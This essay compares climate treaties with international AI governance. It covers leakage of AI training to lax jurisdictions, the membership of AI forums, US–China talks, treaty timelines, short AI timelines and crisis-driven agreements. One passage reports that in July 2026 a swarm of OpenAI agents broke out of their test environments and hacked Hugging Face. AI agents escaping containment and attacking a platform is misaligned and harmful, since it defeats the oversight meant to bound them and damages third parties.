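Leakage could also undermine AI rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may relocate to avoid stricter rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that developers and cloud providers could instead send computing work to data centres in countries with weaker rules, so a company would not have to move its offices.

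It is unclear how many companies would move abroad to avoid regulation. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls for research on how far businesses would go to avoid oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes OpenAI's warning that even modest rules could drive AI development abroad, but treats it sceptically, as part of the industry's case against regulation. Companies that want weaker rules have a reason to exaggerate this threat.

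Frontier training is also hard to move because it needs large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found public cloud services with AI chips in only 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of these cloud regions, and the other 28 countries had 52. Many of those sites would be too small to train a frontier model, but they show that the possible hosts go well beyond today's major compute holders.

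Even a small amount of AI leakage could do serious damage. A climate group that loses 10% of its emissions cuts to leakage still keeps the other 90%, but an AI agreement may prevent very little if 10% of frontier training moves abroad and that share includes the most dangerous project. Released models can also spread without any industry moving. Running one takes only a download and enough chips, while shifting a steelmaker's emissions abroad takes a new or expanded plant.

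### Do the same states cause and suffer the harm?

In climate, the largest emitters are mostly not the worst-hit states, such as the small island states. India is an exception, a large emitter that also suffers dangerous heat and floods. But many large emitters can expect to survive warming that would make some islands uninhabitable.

The major compute holders, by contrast, share the danger from an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control. This weakens one argument for giving every state a say, because the states making the decisions would face the consequences themselves. They should need less persuasion from outsiders than large emitters did.

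Countries with frontier AI projects might accept too much risk because other countries would bear most of the damage. Suppose a project would bring its home country a gain worth 10, with a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world 5,000. If the country would bear 4% of the damage, roughly the US share of world population, its expected loss is 2 and the project looks worthwhile, even though the world's expected loss is 50. In Nordhaus's climate model, countries set their carbon prices too low for the same reason. But if the disaster would destroy the country itself, a government that took this seriously would have good reason to stop for its own sake.

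The people who decide may also be less exposed than their fellow citizens. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate how vulnerable different groups were, from 1 to 5. AI users and the wider public mostly scored 4 or 5, developers 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing infrastructure only 2. The experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. They rated kinds of people and organisations, not countries, so the study can't show which states would suffer most. But it suggests a country can be badly exposed while the companies advising its government are not.

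Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that many developing countries are among the most exposed to biological and cyber attacks that use AI, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure has weak cyber defences, and their economies may depend on a few digital platforms. He gives no figures, but his reasoning is plausible. The same pathogen, for example, would probably kill more people where hospitals fill up sooner.

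### Why outsiders might still need a say

Ryan's essay responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for democracies to coordinate AI rules and share advanced chips while restricting adversaries' access. Ryan argues that states expected to follow rules should help write them. He wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI, and he wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise objects to "small cliques" that write exclusive rules, and calls for wider participation.

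This argument from legitimacy does not depend on who suffers most, because a state may object to a risk others impose on it even if they share that risk. But giving more states a say has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that international coordination can lead to long negotiations and leave countries less room to try different rules. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) says that broad cooperation must not make the leading developers and states less accountable.

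Leaving states out could also make an agreement harder to enforce, because outsiders could host data centres for companies avoiding it or let people use models that its members have banned. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that countries with weak rules or little technical capacity may unintentionally become sources of harm, leaving better-governed countries exposed.

Many possible hosts have few rules to stop this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares rules in jurisdictions with significant but not leading AI capabilities. These jurisdictions increasingly use similar institutions, but they have not converged on binding duties for companies that build general-purpose models. Only three of the provisions the paper examined set both a deadline for reporting an AI incident and a consequence for failing to report.

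Ryan thinks wider participation would also make verification easier, because inspectors need access to the places where the risks are. He acknowledges that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Although that treaty was open to all states, one powerful state, the United States, stopped a decade of work on inspections in 2001 by rejecting the draft. Wide membership can let inspectors into more countries, but only if the states with something to inspect agree.

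The arguments from enforcement and legitimacy support different memberships. Enforcement requires the cooperation of states that could host large data centres or supply the chips for them, which might mean a few dozen governments. Legitimacy requires giving Tuvalu a say too. It has no frontier compute to inspect, and a smaller group could perhaps enforce a chip limit without its help, but that group would still be deciding how much risk Tuvalu's people should bear.

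## Who is admitted to AI forums today?

Since 2023 governments have set up some AI forums that admit a few allies or large powers and others that are open to every UN member. None has yet stopped a state or company from building a frontier model, and few include both the United States and China.

### The G7, the OECD and the safety institutes

The G7 consists of seven rich democracies. The EU also takes part, and the host can invite guests. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions at Évian in June 2026. Executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working lunch. G7 leaders can make only political promises. Their main work on frontier AI has been the Hiroshima code, but the texts they adopted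 at Évian didn't mention it.

The OECD, which collects developers' reports under that code, has 38 member countries, including the United States but not China, and all of them must agree before another can join. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's non-binding AI principles.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The United States joined, but China did not. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes compare testing methods, but the network cannot block a model's release.

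### Summits with changing guest lists

The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite. The United States and China both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 (Business Standard, 2026). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States, but not China, among the signatories to the 2024 Seoul statement. China signed the Paris statement in 2025, but the United States and Britain declined.

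The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 had the support of 88 countries and international organisations, three times as many as Bletchley. It proposed voluntary measures, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (Oweke, 2026) finds that the summits have struggled to turn their promises into lasting coordination. The summits also focused less on frontier risks as the number of signatories grew, but the hosts chose the themes, so the larger membership may not be the reason.

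### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

All 193 UN member states can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed AI adoption and economic growth. The meeting produced no negotiated text. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

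The Dialogue will hold a second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that. Oweke expects governments to review it between October 2027 and August 2028. They could renew it, start negotiating a treaty or close it down.

The UN's scientific panel, which assesses evidence for the Dialogue, has 40 members. They come from all five UN regions and serve as individuals. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

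### Two organisations on opposite sides

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which suggests it will share technology rather than restrict it. The United States is not taking part.

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories by June 2026, including the EU and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement, which avoided the question of Taiwan's status. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, signed a further declaration on supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement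 to secure AI supply chains* (2026). These countries control much of the chip supply but have not used Pax Silica to limit frontier AI.

### The US–China channel

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Each government would use it to warn the other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

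Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

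Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on the AI models built within its borders. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but the host has a lot of control over the meeting. In November 2025 Trump said he would not invite South Africa, a member. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and plans to make AI a main focus, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

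### The forums compared

| Forum | How it chooses members | What it can do | US and China both in? | Closest climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Fixed list; host invites guests | Make political promises | US only | The G8's 2009 emissions goal |
| OECD | Existing members must all agree | Adopt standards, collect reports | US only | None close |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Host invites | Issue declarations | Both signed at Bletchley; only the US at Seoul; only China in Paris | Major Economies Forum |
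| Safety institute network | Governments with testing bodies agree to join | Compare testing methods | US only | Clean Energy Ministerial |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individuals from all UN regions | Assess evidence | States have no seats | IPCC |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discuss; co-chairs write a summary | Yes | COP |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States sign its founding agreement | Organise cooperation on innovation | China only | Asia-Pacific Partnership |
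| Pax Silica | States sign its declaration | Coordinate supply chains | US only | Climate club |
| US–China channel | The two governments | Exchange warnings | Yes | The 2014 US–China announcement |
| G20 | Fixed list; host controls invitations | Make political promises | Yes | The G20's own climate pledges |

The Global Dialogue resembles a COP only in its membership. States can bargain at a COP by withholding their consent, but the Dialogue's summary does not require it. The scientific panel also has less political weight than the IPCC, whose summaries are harder for governments to disown because governments approve them line by line.

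The AI summits work much like the Major Economies Forum, but their membership is not fixed, and they have no treaty body like the COP that could turn their declarations into rules.

In one respect, a small group could do more about AI than about climate change. The G8 countries produced less than half of the world's emissions when they backed a global cut in 2009, but a limit that every G7 country kept would cover most of the world's AI compute, because the United States is a member.

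The other comparisons are weaker:

- The Clean Energy Ministerial and the Asia-Pacific Partnership included both the United States and China. The safety institute network and the Shanghai organisation each leave one of them out.
- Pax Silica offers its members benefits, as a climate club would, but does not require them to limit frontier AI in return.
- The US–China AI channel has no targets, unlike the 2014 climate announcement, and the US government opposes a universal agreement on AI.

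### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain levels of capability. The call is not binding and does not specify those levels.

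The 22 names on the launch list represent 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Some newspapers reported 22 states. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined by then, since the list was still open.

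The United States and China did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were also missing at the launch. But the Netherlands and the Emirates signed, so the group has some influence over chip supply and data centres.

### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments, companies and researchers together on 9 November, partly by video link. Their declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, also commits companies. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves open when that commitment applies.

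The list of signatories changed quickly:

- **9 November:** six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).
- **10 November:** nine governments, now including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer on the list.
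- **23 November:** 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to Macron's message to the Bridgetown summit, reported by dpa-AFX.

The wording was not entirely settled either. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text both name verification as an urgent priority, but the Canadian version omits verification from the same sentence.

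Bessent attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft was on the 10 November list.

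*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the call for having no means of enforcement. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets. This condition would add the kind of penalty a climate club uses, but the declaration does not include it.

### What governments want

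The US government opposes giving a global body authority over AI. The Irish Times reports that Trump promised the UN in September to resist any "globalist scheme of control". He rejected closer cooperation with China because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Bessent argues that staying ahead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That concern is reasonable, but a lead does not protect a country from accidents with its own models. The United States does accept other kinds of cooperation, and in June 34 countries joined it in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

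China says it wants rules made through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that governments should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework". He also criticised Pax Silica as an attempt to build "exclusive small circles". But China did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, and it is building its own organisation with about 15% of the UN's members. Its position also suits its interests, because rules that slowed frontier development would set back the leading country most, and consensus would let China block any rule it disliked.

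The middle powers argue that they need oversight because AI risks cross borders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this reason for joining the Norwegian-Finnish call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

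But the call's sponsors are also willing to work outside the UN. Stubb would prefer a UN body but is open to other arrangements, partly so that countries wary of the UN don't reject the idea. Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up because they are more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Matthias Spielkamp, a critic at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks any world agreement would take years. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws against AI companies now.

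Many developing countries want to help write the rules before they depend on technology and standards made elsewhere. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says they value the UN because it is the only place where every country can take part. He also cites tax and debt, where they are still trying to change systems that richer countries shaped.

Giving these countries a say would probably change what the talks are about. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help building AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A universal forum might therefore have to offer poorer countries better access to AI to win their support for limits on frontier models, much as climate talks have had to offer money alongside emissions cuts.

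## Do short AI timelines favour a small group?

Someone can accept that every state has an interest in frontier AI and still think that a few states should act first, because there may be no time for anything else. The argument has three steps:

1. Dangerous AI systems may arrive within a few years.
2. A treaty open to every state takes longer than that to negotiate and bring into force.
3. The states able to limit frontier AI should therefore agree among themselves first and let others join later.

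Naím and Victor also wanted the most important states to go first on climate, but delay could matter more for AI. A country that cuts its emissions five years late still reduces warming, but a limit on dangerous AI may be of little use once somebody has built and released the system it was meant to prevent.

### How soon might dangerous systems arrive?

Forecasts from 2026 differ by about two decades. At the fast end, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in April that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's tests in March suggested that the best model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. If the doubling continued at that rate, by the middle of 2027 AI systems could complete tasks that take a person a month, and by the second half of 2028 tasks that take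 a year. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the starting point for this extrapolation is uncertain.

In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

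A system could be dangerous well before it meets that definition. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first step is therefore a serious possibility even for someone who expects general AI in 2050.

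But a small group's speed helps only if the danger arrives after the group's agreement takes effect and before a universal one would have. Suppose both sets of talks open in January 2027, and the small group needs two years while the universal forum needs five. The small group's advantage then covers 2029 to 2031. Clark estimates a 60% chance that his event will come before then, when neither agreement would be ready. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, general AI will probably come after both agreements are ready. The case for a small group is strongest for dates in between, such as the years before Metaculus's 2032. If the danger is only a year or two away, governments would have to rely on steps that need no treaty, such as domestic rules and emergency contacts.

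### How long do treaties take?

The assumption that a small group would be three years faster has little support in the climate record. This table separates the time negotiators took to agree on a text, the time until enough governments had ratified it, and the fixed wait before it took effect:

| Treaty | Opening of talks to text | Text to last ratification needed | Wait before taking effect | Total |
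|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC | 15 months (February 1991 to May 1992) | 19 months | 3 months | 37 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 32 months (April 1995 to December 1997) | 83 months | 3 months | 118 months |
| Paris Agreement | 48 months (December 2011 to December 2015) | 10 months | 1 month | 59 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 25 months (April 2022 to May 2024) | Still waiting after 29 months, in October 2026 | 3 to 4 months | More than 54 months |

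About 150 states wrote the UNFCCC in 15 months, with help from the IPCC's first assessment of the science, published in 1990. The treaty set no binding limits on emissions. The talks that did set binding limits took about twice as long, even though those limits applied to only 38 countries.

Most of Kyoto's delay came after the negotiations. Iceland's ratification in May 2002 met the minimum number of countries, but the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it 30 months later. A smaller group would have waited just as long if it had needed the same large emitters.

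None of the small climate groups produced a binding text, so they are not examples of faster binding agreements. The Asia-Pacific Partnership adopted its non-binding charter within six months, but a universal forum can also issue a political statement quickly. Universal treaties can take longer than the time available, so that part of the second step is correct, but the climate record doesn't show that binding agreements among a few states are quicker.

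### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. This group was much smaller than the one that wrote the UNFCCC, but it took longer to write its treaty.

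The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification as of late October 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member of the organisation, so all three member ratifications are still needed. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

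The treaty would do little to limit frontier AI even if it were in force. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design by Villalobos and Maas, points out that the treaty makes exceptions for national security, defence, private companies and work done before a system's release. Parties can choose how to address companies' activities. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. A country outside the original group can join only if every party agrees.

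### A broad convention with faster protocols

Several proposals would start with a framework convention open to all and use protocols to deal with urgent risks. The aim is to avoid choosing between a slow universal treaty and a quick agreement among a few states.

Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid convention that would set broad aims for all of AI but include detailed duties wherever governments already agree. It could ban certain highly advanced systems, such as those that might escape control or be easy to misuse. It would also list the protocols that governments must negotiate next, perhaps with deadlines. A new or existing institution would start checking compliance immediately, and countries that followed the rules could get easier access to markets or to the benefits of AI.

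They think a convention like this could prevent a split between a treaty led by the United States and another led by China. But they accept that vague duties might delay urgent action, and that some governments would do only the minimum. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments tend to choose a framework convention when they are already in a stalemate, which then slows the convention's protocols.

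The second proposal comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggest a convention with three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. They list nine possible protocols and would start with one on safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers:

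- Systems with negligible global risk would need no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards.
- Riskier systems that the world was still willing to tolerate could be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could build a system in the highest tier until better safety measures made its risk tolerable.

A core group could adopt this protocol first, although it should eventually apply to every country. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would leave the creation of most new institutions to the protocols so that countries could agree on the convention faster. They also argue for starting on benefit-sharing early, because governments may find it easier to promise a share of AI's gains before anyone has received them.

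Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares such a convention with the climate convention and reports his view that any lasting approach must give all states a meaningful stake.

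Balakrishnan's proposal was much less detailed than the other two and set out no protocols. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, and told reporters afterwards that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He suggested starting with scientific cooperation, comparable tests and a way to report serious incidents quickly across borders. Elsewhere in the speech, he supported flexible coalitions that would move ahead while staying open to others, but he was discussing multilateral reform in general and gave two trade agreements as examples.

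The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, separately asked governments at the Bridgetown summit in November to draw up a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

### What delay does the climate precedent warn of?

Negotiations on the UNFCCC opened in February 1991, and the first period with binding emissions targets began almost 17 years later, in January 2008. If AI talks opened in January 2027 and took as long, the first binding limits would apply in late 2043. That could be soon enough if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, but much too late if the other forecasts are.

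Other conventions have had similar delays. Villalobos and Maas note that the two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect 10 and 21 years after the convention did. But governments concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent convention on the ozone layer, and the two treaties took effect about four months apart. The structure therefore doesn't have to be slow, at least for a problem as manageable as ozone.

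Deadlines for protocols would help only a little, because a treaty can require governments to negotiate by a certain date but can't make them agree, as the missed deadline at Copenhagen showed.

A protocol for a core group could also exclude the United States. Under most framework conventions, only countries that have joined the convention can join its protocols. If an AI convention had this rule, the United States would have to join the universal treaty before it could join the safety protocol, and its government is unlikely to do that. Negotiators could avoid this problem by using a separate agreement open to countries outside the convention, as some other treaty systems do.

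It might also be hard to start the talks with broad support. On 25 November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee passed a draft resolution about the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU objected. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected, but said their objections were mainly about procedure. The General Assembly could open treaty talks by a vote like this, but it could not make the United States take part.

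### Would two rivals be quicker?

Any agreement that limits most frontier compute needs the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, argues that neither can accept enforceable limits at present. The United States sees no reason to restrict its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

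Nuclear arms control shows how much the speed of talks between rivals can vary. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the START talks on cutting long-range nuclear weapons in 1982 and signed a treaty in 1991. It took effect in 1994, so the process took longer than Kyoto's. In 1963 the same two governments and Britain settled a treaty against most nuclear tests in ten days, and it took effect less than three months later. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and finished quickly by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement could be equally quick if it left out whatever was hardest to check, but that might mean leaving out secret training runs.

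Villalobos and Maas warn that a treaty rushed through under pressure could be ineffective, and that its mistakes could remain for decades because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. A small group can change its rules more easily, but a new government in one member country can also end the arrangement more easily. Governments could reduce the risk of lasting mistakes by setting an expiry date. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a more permanent agreement. An AI agreement that expired after two or three years would let its members update a compute threshold before it became outdated, though any member could also leave when the agreement expired.

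The third step therefore holds only in a weaker form. The United States and China should not wait for every other government before agreeing on useful measures, such as their planned channel for warning each other about AI incidents. But other governments are not holding them back, and universal talks need not delay them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that governments can pursue several agreements at once.

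### Could a crisis force an agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over a system. They don't want a crisis, but they argue that one could weaken opposition and make leaders see inaction as too damaging. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules for banks.

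The response to Chernobyl supports part of their argument. Five months after the accident, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on providing help. The first took effect a month later. The agency was open to all states, and it moved faster on a binding text than any of the climate groups did. But the drafters could use the agency's existing guidelines on both subjects, and the conventions set no rules for how governments should run their reactors. Governments adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations only in 1994, and it took effect in 1996, ten years after the accident.

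AI has already had a smaller test of this kind. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China agreed on a warning channel that month, but it set no limits on their models. As after Chernobyl, governments found it easier to promise warnings than to restrict what they did at home. A more harmful incident might change their minds, but it might also lead each side to blame the other. Some AI disasters could also leave no chance to negotiate afterwards.

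Wilkinson and colleagues also stress that the opportunity to make rules after a crisis is short, and that rules made then can be bad. They recommend preparing draft treaties, agreed warning signs and technical tools in advance. Chatham House suggests that drafting could start sooner if governments left enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the treaty was about to take effect. That would make the drafts easier to write, but the postponed questions are the ones that divided the largest emitters for decades. Governments would have to decide in the weeks after a disaster who must stop training and who may inspect.
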